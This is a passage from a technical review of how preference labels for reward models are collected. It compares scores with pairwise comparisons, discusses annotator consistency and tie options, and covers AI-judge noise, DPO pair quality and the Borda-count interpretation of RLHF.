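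Human scores and human comparisons gave different results for 59% of the pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo both scored and compared answers for 42,000 pairs, the figure was 58%. (The paper's introduction swaps the two numbers.) But a tie in only one format counts as a disagreement, and such ties account for most of the human figure.

| Result for the same pair, human annotators | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
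| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Scores tied, comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Scores had a winner, comparison tied | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

When scoring and direct comparison both produced a winner, the winner was the same 66% of the time. Mismatches were more common between answers with similar scores. The average gap between the two scores was 1.28 points when the winners differed and 1.58 when they matched.

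Ordinary differences between people could explain much of the remaining disagreement, since one group scored the answers and another compared them. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement within the comparison format, by checking a fourth annotator against the combined verdict of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, with half credit given when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table above by the same rule gives 63.1% agreement between the two formats. The two figures are not fully comparable, because both sides of the second pool three people, which should raise agreement. Still, they suggest that changing the format may have mattered little more than changing the annotator.

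That explanation does not apply to the AI judge, because the same model gave both the scores and the choices. However, many of its labels were ties. It scored the two answers equally in 57% of pairs, and the researchers recorded a tie in the comparison whenever its choice changed with the order of the answers. GPT-4 was somewhat more consistent in a smaller test, where its scores and choices disagreed 50% of the time.

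The researchers asked annotators to explain some of their labels to find out what they paid attention to. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and neither answer followed them. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, one of them because the first was "kind of boring in comparison". The people who scored the answers checked each one against the rules and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. For another prompt, with two decent answers, people who compared them looked for small faults that separated them, while people who scored them explained why each was good and gave them a 6 and a 7.

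These examples make it plausible that the format changes what people look for, though not always in the same direction. According to the paper's abstract, annotators reward dense answers when scoring and accurate ones when comparing. In the fill-in-the-blank case, however, the researchers report that density helped an answer in the comparison and hurt it in the scoring.

The format also affected which training data seemed better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and for each prompt, each reward model selected the answer to which it gave the highest reward. People judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's usual win rate.

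| How people judged the result | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By scoring | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on comparisons gave a clear advantage when people evaluated the models by comparing answers, but none when they scored them. With a different reward model and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the pattern was more symmetrical, and each kind of training did better by three to six points when the evaluation used the same format as the training data. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the scores to pairs and used the same loss for both reward models, so it came from the labels rather than the training method. Popular chatbot tests such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rely on comparisons, so they may overrate models trained on comparisons.

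### Both labels from the same annotators

Nvidia's researchers removed the difference between groups by having the same people give both labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe how three to five annotators read each prompt with two answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then chose one of seven options:

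- answer 1 is much better, better or slightly better;
- answer 2 is slightly better, better or much better;
- neither response is valid.

The researchers left out a "both equal" option to make annotators look for small differences. They reserved "neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that choosing the better response would be pointless. In one example from the guidelines, the user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and both answers are wrong. The researchers excluded the "neither response is valid" labels from the preference data.

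They coded the other six options from −3 to 3. For each pair, they kept the three labels closest to one another and rounded their average. They then dropped the 10% of pairs whose three labels still spanned more than two points, and the 22% whose rounded average was zero, which left 7,118 pairs. They measured agreement at each step with weighted Cohen's kappa, as Zhang and colleagues did.

| Stage | Kappa |
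|---|---|
| Raw preferences | 0.489 |
| Three closest labels, wide disagreements dropped | 0.843 |
| Pairs with an average of zero also dropped | 0.878 |

The final figure is higher than the 0.791 for the dataset's helpfulness scores, but it is little evidence of how reliably people compare, because deleting the labels that disagree raises agreement in any format. The raw figure of 0.489 is a better guide, and it shows only moderate agreement. It is still higher than the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues found when they inferred preferences from individual annotators' scores in HelpSteer2. This weakly suggests an advantage to asking for preferences directly, although only the inferred preferences could be ties.

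The filtering did help training. Without the step that removed wide disagreements, the best reward model's score on a standard benchmark fell from 93.7 to 92.7. With every annotator's label included as well, it fell further, to 92.3.

Scores and preferences matched far better here than in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The correlation between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90. This is unsurprising, since the same people gave both labels in one sitting and could see both answers while scoring.

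Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Two answers can both deserve a 3 on a five-point scale although one is better, and a comparison can record that difference. But some of this consistency may come from the instructions rather than a shared view of quality, because annotators had to choose one answer and were instructed to prefer the shorter one if everything else was tied.

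#### Do the extra distinctions make a better reward model?

With the paired labels, Wang and colleagues could train reward models on the same answers in different ways. A regression model learns to predict the helpfulness score of a single answer by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the annotators' score. A Bradley-Terry model learns from the chosen and rejected answers by minimising the usual loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the chosen answer's predicted reward minus the rejected one's.

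The usual loss ignores the strength of the preference. The researchers therefore tested two others, with $m$ set to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta r - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta r)$$

The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between two answers' rewards when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, gives stronger preferences more weight, as if a "much better" pair appeared three times in the dataset.

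| Predicted gap $\Delta r$ | Annotators' label | Usual loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right order) | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 (right order) | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 (wrong order) | Slightly better | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 (wrong order) | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss is identical in the two middle rows because $\Delta r - m$ is −2 in both, although the model orders one pair correctly and the other incorrectly. The scaled loss penalises the wrong order more, and it does not require the reward gap to reach any particular size. It should also be less sensitive to labelling errors, which the researchers expect to be more common among slight preferences.

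The reward models were tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model's score is the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly, averaged over four categories. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

| Training data | Loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | Regression | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | Usual | 91.5 |
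| Comparisons | Margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Scaled | 92.7 |
| Scores, then comparisons | Usual | 92.7 |
| Scores, then comparisons | Margin | 93.0 |
| Scores, then comparisons | Scaled | 93.7 |

Extrapolating from the regression model's weights through those of the best combined model then brought the score to 94.1. That was the highest of more than 140 reward models on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

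Training on scores alone worked as well as training on comparisons alone, even though the benchmark consists of comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Training on both gave the best result. But many of these gaps are under a point, and the researchers used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to report, so the exact order of the middle rows may not mean much.

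Scores did worse when the researchers converted them to pairs. When they replaced the comparisons used to train the best combined model with pairs derived from the helpfulness scores, the model reached 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from. The difference was larger when they trained a language model with DPO. The model trained on direct comparisons won 40.4% of its matches on AlpacaEval and 52.8% on Arena-Hard, while the one trained on converted scores won 32.6% and 47.7%. AI judges decided these matches by comparing answers, which may favour the model trained on comparisons. Still, the results count against the common practice of turning ratings into preference pairs, and scores seem most useful when a model trains on them as scores.

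### Are AI judges also better at comparing?

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found in *Elo-Evolve* that an AI judge's scores were 4.5 times as noisy as its comparisons. Experts had rated 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to score each piece five times and to compare 1,037 pairs, and checked the results against the experts' ratings.

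The scores were almost useless. For every extra point from the experts, the model's score rose by an average of only 0.028, so a piece that experts rated 5 would score about 0.11 points higher than one they rated 1. The expert ratings explained 0.3% of the variation in the model's scores. To express this as noise on the experts' scale, the researchers multiplied the leftover variation in the scores, 0.707, by $\sqrt{2}$, because a comparison involves two scores, and divided by the slope:

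$$\sigma_{\text{scores}} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\times 0.707}{0.028} \approx 35.7, \qquad \sigma_{\text{comparisons}} \approx 7.9$$

The second number is the researchers' estimate, using the Thurstone model, of the noise in direct comparisons of pieces one expert point apart. It is much lower than the first, but the comparisons were still poor. The model's choices matched the experts' on 55.1% of these pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same formula, noise of 35.7 corresponds to 51.1%. Accuracy rose to about 64% for pieces two or three points apart and fell to 56% for pieces four points apart, though the researchers had only 53 pairs in that last group.

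The 4.5-fold ratio therefore describes a judge that could barely score answers and was slightly better at comparing them. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the slope in its denominator, which is close to zero. Doubling the slope to 0.056 would halve the ratio, but the judge would still be very poor.

*Elo-Evolve* also includes a training experiment, in which comparisons had a much smaller advantage. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model either on scores from a separate reward model or on Qwen3-14B's verdicts on whether the trained model's answers beat an opponent's. After 500 steps, the model trained on scores won 49.0% of its matches on AlpacaEval, while three models, each trained against a single larger opponent, won between 46.5% and 51.2%. After a correction for answer length, the model trained on scores had a higher win rate than all three, and only the paper's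 full method, which changes opponents during training, did better (38.0% against 37.4%). The reward model had learned from human preferences, so its scores were probably much better than those of a model simply asked for a number from 1 to 5.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia found similar results. They trained some models to read both answers together and state which was better, with or without written reasons. None exceeded 90.0 on RewardBench, while every reward model they trained to score answers one at a time reached at least 91.5. GPT-4o, asked to compare answers without special training, reached 86.7. An AI judge not trained for the task may compare answers better than it scores them, but training can make a model good at scoring.

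### What if there is no settled preference to report?

Scores and comparisons both assume that annotators have a preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that they often have none, particularly in judgments about values, and that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine people's labels.

Their argument draws on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. Such people may have no opinion and answer only to be cooperative. Others form a preference on the spot, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Psychologists have also documented preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number. If preferences work like this, a conflict between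 someone's scores and choices need not mean that either format failed to measure a true preference, because the person may not have had one.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that use scales of roughly 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rate a model's answers, one annotator saw the same exchange of greetings three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. These are extreme cases. Across the PluriHarms prompts judged equivalent, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. However, there were only three such pairs of prompts, and a single researcher made the judgment.

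The paper's main result is that leaving out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out. An appendix describes simulations that drew five annotators at a time. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

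The result depends on how the researchers defined inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random groups of the same person's ratings. But prompts on one theme can vary widely in how harmful they are, so an annotator who separates mild prompts from dangerous ones could look less consistent than one who rates every self-harm prompt as 90. The filter may therefore have removed some of the most discerning annotators along with the careless ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

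All of this evidence comes from ratings, and the filtering result comes from ratings of prompts. It shows that scores can be unstable, but only suggests that comparisons might be. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task than stating an abstract preference, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The stability of comparisons is most doubtful for qualities such as political neutrality, because people choosing between two answers still have to decide what "neutral" means.

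Developers can test annotators' consistency at little expense. The paper suggests showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. The same check would work for comparisons, ideally with the order of the two answers reversed the second time.

### Do the findings hold for long answers?

Participants in Shah and colleagues' study could take in most items at a glance. Comparing helped them most when they had to estimate a physical quantity, such as an area or a distance. It helped least with taglines, the task most like judging a model's writing, where the error rate fell only from 31% to 29%. Only the spelling task involved reading whole paragraphs, and people who compared the paragraphs still got 40% wrong. We should not expect the large gains at the top of that table when annotators compare two pages of legal advice.

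The answers that Bansal and colleagues used were also short, averaging just under 50 words, and came from a model far weaker than those of 2026. Crowdworkers gave most of them above-average scores, which left little room to tell them apart. Today's models often produce two good answers to the same prompt, so ties and near-ties may be just as common now. But their answers are also longer, so a person comparing two of them has more to keep in mind.

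*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to current practice. Its annotators judged ordinary chatbot answers, some several paragraphs long, under detailed guidelines that told them to search the internet when unsure of a fact. Reward models trained on their scores were about as good as those trained on their comparisons. But because every annotator both scored and compared answers, the study cannot show how well people would score an answer they saw on its own, as a user does when rating a chatbot's reply.

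A direct test would repeat Shah and colleagues' design with long answers that contain known errors, and randomly assign annotators to score or compare them. Until someone runs it, the main argument for comparing long answers is that people can make finer distinctions between answers with equal scores. A developer who already pays annotators to read both answers can ask them for both scores and a comparison, as Nvidia did.

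## What does a comparison leave out about the quality of an answer?

An annotator who prefers answer A to answer B may be choosing between two excellent answers or two useless ones, and the label is the same either way. The label also does not record how much better A is than B. When several annotators disagree about a pair, their choices alone do not show why.

### The same label for good pairs and bad pairs

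The amount that a developer can add to every reward without changing the Bradley-Terry loss can even differ from prompt to prompt. Let $h(x)$ be any number that depends only on the prompt, and add it to the reward of every answer to that prompt. Then

$$\begin{aligned} p'(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) &= \sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+h(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+h(x)]\big) \\ &= \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big) = p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \end{aligned}$$

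Suppose that, on some ideal scale, the answers to one prompt deserve a 9 and an 8, and the answers to another deserve a 2 and a 1. Both pairs have a gap of 1, so they produce the same labels and the same loss. A reward model that gave 9 and 8 to the bad answers and 2 and 1 to the good ones would fit the comparisons equally well. If the model had instead been trained on annotators' ratings with a squared-error loss, each of those scores would have had a loss of $7^2 = 49$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure.

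### When does the missing level matter?

It does not matter for the main purpose of a reward model, which is to train a language model. Shifting the rewards changes the average reward to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)+h(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x)\big]$$

The last term does not depend on the language model's answer, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model does not depend on the reward, so the best model is the same with or without the shift. The shift also does not change which of several answers to one prompt scores highest.

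Reward scores cause problems when developers compare them with a fixed threshold or with the scores of answers to different prompts. They make these comparisons to decide whether an answer is good enough to show, whether the system should decline to answer, and which examples to keep in a training set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a reward score isn't the probability that an answer is correct, so anyone using it to route requests or block unsafe answers has to calibrate it first.

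In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this affects data filtering. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, each with four answers that annotators had rated individually for helpfulness on a scale of 0 to 4. They scored all the answers with six public reward models and kept the top 30% for each model.

Score thresholds did not carry over between datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but for five of the six scoring models it kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2. Part of this change may reflect a real difference in quality, since different models wrote the answers in HelpSteer2. But the human ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly varied from one prompt to another, while differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the scoring models'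 scores. Three of the six scoring models were trained on ratings, so the pairwise loss can't be the only cause.

A training experiment isolates the effect better. The researchers trained small models on four rated answers to each of 5,239 prompts. One version learned both the differences between a prompt's answers and their average rating. Another learned only the differences, which is roughly what comparisons provide. At the larger of two model sizes, the differences-only version was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly against 75.3%. But when each version picked the top 30% of answers across 1,123 new prompts, the differences-only version's picks had a mean rating 0.12 points lower. In a similar experiment on HelpSteer2, a Bradley-Terry model's picks were 0.18 points worse than those of the version that learned averages. These rating differences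 are modest on a scale of 0 to 4.

The same study also contains good evidence that reward models still learn something about the level of quality. The answers that the six public models picked had a mean rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then removed each model's information about the prompt by subtracting the average score of other, separately generated answers to the same prompt. This cannot change the ranking within a prompt, yet the mean rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was largest for two of the models trained on pairwise preferences. Reward models probably learn about the level of quality because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. If it learns from pairs to give evasive answers lower scores, it will tend to give low scores to all the answers to a prompt when they are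 all evasive.

This information is useful but incomplete. The models could have gained another 0.36 to 0.48 points by keeping more answers from some prompts and fewer from others, without changing any ranking within a prompt. Perfect rankings within prompts would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 points more. Some of this shortfall is noise, since each rating came from one annotator. It is also unclear how much language models benefit from better filtering, because a preliminary test found no difference between models trained on the two selections.

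### Letting annotators reject both answers

The best of several answers can still be bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call picking such an answer choosing the "least bad" option, and propose a small change to the annotators' task that would let a system detect when this happens. Annotators may reject all the answers they see, and these rejections become training data, whereas Nvidia discarded the "neither response is valid" labels.

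Rejection gets a fixed reward of zero, so the probabilities for two answers with rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$ become

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{1+e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}, \qquad p(\text{neither}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

Two pairs with the same gap now produce different data.

| Rewards of A and B | Choose A | Choose B | Choose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

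Among annotators who pick an answer, A wins 73% of the time in both rows, as before. But adding a constant to both rewards would change how often annotators choose neither, so the data now determines where zero lies on the reward scale. Annotators would usually prefer an answer with a reward above zero to no answer.

The zero point still depends on the prompt. Rho and Lee note that people demand more of a factual answer than of a creative one. A positive reward therefore means "good enough for this request", which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to show an answer. It doesn't establish that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

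Rho and Lee tested the idea on the sentiment of film reviews. With ordinary selection, more than twice as many unacceptable answers got through with 32 candidates as with 1. A system that could return nothing when no candidate passed the threshold let through 70% fewer. Any system that sometimes declines will make fewer such mistakes, so the number of good answers it withholds matters just as much. The task is also much simpler than judging legal or medical advice.

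Developers who use this method have to keep the original proportions of the data. Suppose annotators reject both answers in 10% of cases, and a developer resamples the data so that these cases make up half of it. By Rho and Lee's formula, every estimated reward falls by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. An answer with a true reward of 2 would then appear unacceptable.

An ordinary tie option would not show how good the answers are. Annotators might choose it for two answers that both deserve a 9 and also for two that both deserve a 2, so a developer who wants to know the level of quality needs separate "both good" and "both bad" options.

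### What can a vote count reveal?

A single comparison doesn't show how much better one answer is than the other, and many comparisons of the same pair don't reliably show it either. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap in rewards from the share of votes, but people often agree about small differences. If two answers are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose the one without it, and the Bradley-Terry model will assign a large gap to a trivial fault. The size of the gap matters most when training can improve answers to one prompt only by making answers to another worse, a problem that Zhao and colleagues analyse.

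Annotators' habits can also distort the vote. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who don't read everything carefully and fall back on defaults, such as preferring concise answers or familiar formats. When two answers are close, a default can outweigh the difference people notice and reverse the majority. A reward model can fit such votes perfectly, but without further assumptions, researchers can't use the choices to distinguish what people value from what they failed to read.

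An even vote is harder still to interpret. Each annotator may be unsure and might choose differently if asked again. Half may firmly prefer A and half B. Or none may have a preference, but all have to pick an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, however many a developer collects.

They represent each judgment as $+1$ for A, $-1$ for B or $0$ for no preference. A forced choice turns every $0$ into a fair coin flip. Three numbers then describe a pair:

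- $\mu$ is the average judgment;
- $\alpha$ is the share of judgments that are $0$;
- $\tau$ is the variance between annotators in each person's own average judgment, so it measures stable disagreement.

The probability that a random annotator picks A is $(1+\mu)/2$. Since $\alpha$ and $\tau$ don't appear in it, the votes are compatible with every combination that satisfies

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

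If 70% of people choose A, $\mu$ is 0.4, and anywhere from 0% to 60% of the judgments could be random choices by people with no preference. The range is widest when the vote is even and $\mu = 0$, because all of the judgments could then be random.

| What lies behind a 50–50 vote | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Same person repeats their choice | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
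| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A developer needs both measures in the last two columns to tell all the cases apart. Asking the same people twice shows whether they are split into groups with firm preferences, and a "no preference" option shows whether they consider the answers tied. Each case calls for a different response. More votes help if people are unsure, but groups that firmly disagree may need different answers, and if nobody prefers either answer, the pair may not belong in the dataset.

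Estimating these numbers for a single pair takes far more than the three to five labels that developers often buy. The researchers' simulations used 512 forced choices per pair, plus up to 64 repeated judgments and 64 with a "no preference" option, and they used only synthetic data. But one of the paper's results is practical even with few labels per pair:

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

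Here $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two annotators disagree about a pair, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one annotator disagrees with their own earlier choice. Because the formula holds for every pair, it also holds for averages over many pairs. A developer can therefore estimate how much of a dataset's disagreement is stable by showing each annotator some items twice, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

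The estimate assumes that only a person's stable views link their two choices, so annotators who remember their first choice will seem to hold firmer views than they do. Stable disagreement can also come from someone misreading the guidelines the same way every time, so it does not necessarily reflect a difference in values.

### Choosing between near-equal answers

Training data commonly includes pairs of answers that annotators can barely separate. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs built from AI ratings. In 7,387 of them, the two ratings are less than half a point apart on a ten-point scale, according to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In one pair, the prompt asks for a more creative word in a sentence about a brainstorming session. The answers differ only in that one has "into" where the other has "to". Both are rated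 8, yet the dataset records one as chosen and the other as rejected.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how AI judges handle such pairs. Each of the 29 tasks had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared every pair 50 times and scored each answer out of 10, also 50 times. The scores averaged 9.3 for one set of answers and 9.4 for the other. On a typical task, the two answers were 0.19 points apart when GPT-4o-mini scored them and 0.36 points apart when GPT-4.1-mini did.

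On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict on the same pair. These differences were concentrated in a minority of tasks. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Each judge also had eight tasks on which more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from its most common one.

Yagubyan describes these verdicts as forced choices that exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. However, the prompts allowed the judges to answer "tie". That was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict on three tasks and GPT-4o-mini's on none, so offering a tie option may not be enough to make an AI judge use it. The small gaps in scores also don't prove that the answers were equally good. When most scores are above 9, a ten-point scale leaves little room to show real differences, and Nvidia's annotators often had consistent preferences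 between answers with equal scores. The unstable verdicts are better evidence of guessing than the stable ones.

The study also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 tasks. But the answers labelled A were GPT-4o-mini's own, so it may have been favouring its own style rather than the first position.

Setting the judges' temperature to zero cut the average rate of dissenting verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes an arbitrary verdict repeatable without making it more accurate. Repeating the judgment at the normal temperature is more informative but takes many runs. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and for the less stable tasks even 50 runs were not enough.

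A tie label helps because it gives the reward model a different target. With a single winner, the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta r)$ keeps falling as the gap $\Delta r$ grows, so training pushes the two rewards apart even if the winner was a coin flip. If the developer instead splits the label evenly, as Christiano and colleagues did, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta r) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta r)$$

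which is lowest when the gap is zero. The same approach works for repeated verdicts. A developer who stores a 28–22 split as 56% to 44%, rather than as a win, trains the model towards a gap of 0.24 instead of an ever larger one.

### Do pairs of better answers train better models?

The loss doesn't depend on how good the two answers are, so a pair of good answers might improve a model no more than a pair of bad ones. Pang and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They selected 2,000 high-quality and 2,000 low-quality pairs from UltraFeedback, trained two models on each set with DPO, and measured how often the trained models beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

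| Model and measure | Before DPO | High-quality pairs | Low-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, win rate | 10.2% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, corrected for length | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B, win rate | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B, corrected for length | 2.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

Mistral did slightly better with the high-quality pairs and Llama did slightly worse, though Pang and colleagues conclude that quality has a slight positive effect. Results with the two kinds of pairs differed by only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. For comparison, the standard errors of the starting models' win rates were about 1.0 point for Llama and 0.4 for Mistral.

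To isolate the effect of answer quality, the researchers chose pairs in which both answers had the same rating. That left no known preference to learn, which may be why both Llama models ended up worse than before training. The result suggests that good answers can't make up for arbitrary labels, but it doesn't show whether a real preference between two good answers is more useful than one between two bad answers.

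He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested that question directly and found a large effect. They had Llama-3.1-70B score answers from 17 models on a scale of 0 to 9, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on sets of 30,000 pairs. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores had the same distribution in every set. Models trained on pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or more averaged 9.35 points higher across benchmarks than models trained on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. On Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts, the difference was 17.1 points.

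This compares the two extremes. When He and colleagues added a preference for high scores to a dataset they had already improved in other ways, the average rose by only 1.4 points. The high-scoring answers may also have come from stronger models or easier prompts, so quality may not explain the whole difference.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, also found that better chosen answers train better models when the gap stays the same. Their theory explains how this fits with a loss that ignores the level. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

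$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1. Then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and the optimal model reproduces the chosen answers. Developers usually set $\beta$ much lower, but the example shows that the content of the answers matters despite the invariance. Two pairs can have the same label and the same loss but contain different texts, and DPO makes the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected one. A pair of answers that score 9 and 8 therefore gives the model a good answer to move towards, unlike a pair that score 2 and 1.

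Pan and colleagues add that the quality of the rejected answers has little effect, but that seems to hold only while they are clearly worse than the preferred ones. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), researchers generated 200 answers per prompt and always used a preferred answer whose reward was two standard deviations above the average. The trained Llama model won 48.2% of its matches, after a correction for length, when the rejected answer was two standard deviations below the average, but only 34.6% when it was one standard deviation above. Both answers in the latter pairs were good, but they differed too little.

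The best pairs therefore seem to have a good chosen answer and a clearly worse rejected one, but a developer can't find them with comparisons alone. He et al. could select pairs by quality only because an AI judge had already scored every answer separately.

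## Would unlimited, error-free comparisons be enough?

Better annotators and more data would solve many of the problems described so far. Zhao and colleagues argue that one problem would remain even if annotators compared every pair of answers to every prompt without error. Training often improves some answers at the expense of others, and comparisons don't show which improvements matter most.

A model that could learn the best answer to each prompt separately would not face this trade-off. In practice, a model has a limited set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step, and it can't always predict which one suits a prompt. It therefore has to use the same strategy for many prompts. Zhao and colleagues compare training to an election in which the prompts are the voters and the strategies are the candidates.

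### An election with three prompts

Suppose a model has three strategies and can't tell three prompts apart, so it must answer all three with the same strategy. The table, adapted from an example in the paper, shows how good each strategy's answers are.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

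C is the best choice overall, but it doesn't rank first on any prompt. On prompts 1 and 2, annotators prefer A to C and C to B. On prompt 3, they prefer B to C and C to A. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats on each prompt. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so A wins.

If C's value is 0.1 instead of 0.9 on all three prompts, the order on each prompt stays the same, and so do all the comparisons. But C's total falls from 2.7 to 0.3, and A becomes the best choice. No method that uses only the comparisons can choose correctly in both cases. A is the safer choice, because C's total is only 1.35 times A's (2.7/2) when C is best, while A's total is 6.7 times C's (2/0.3) when A is best.

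If the model could recognise prompt 3, it could use B there and A elsewhere, for a total of 3, and comparisons would be enough. The loss comes from combining ordinal labels with a model that can't adapt its strategy to each prompt.

### Why RLHF behaves like a Borda count

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the usual reward-model loss ranks answers by their Borda scores. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of comparisons between answers $y$ and $z$ that $y$ wins. When the loss is at its minimum, changing any answer's reward slightly makes no difference to it, which requires that

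$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

for every answer $y$, where $z$ is a random rival. The left side is how often $y$ actually wins, which is its Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1. The right side is how often the reward model predicts that it will win, and this rises with $r(y)$. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

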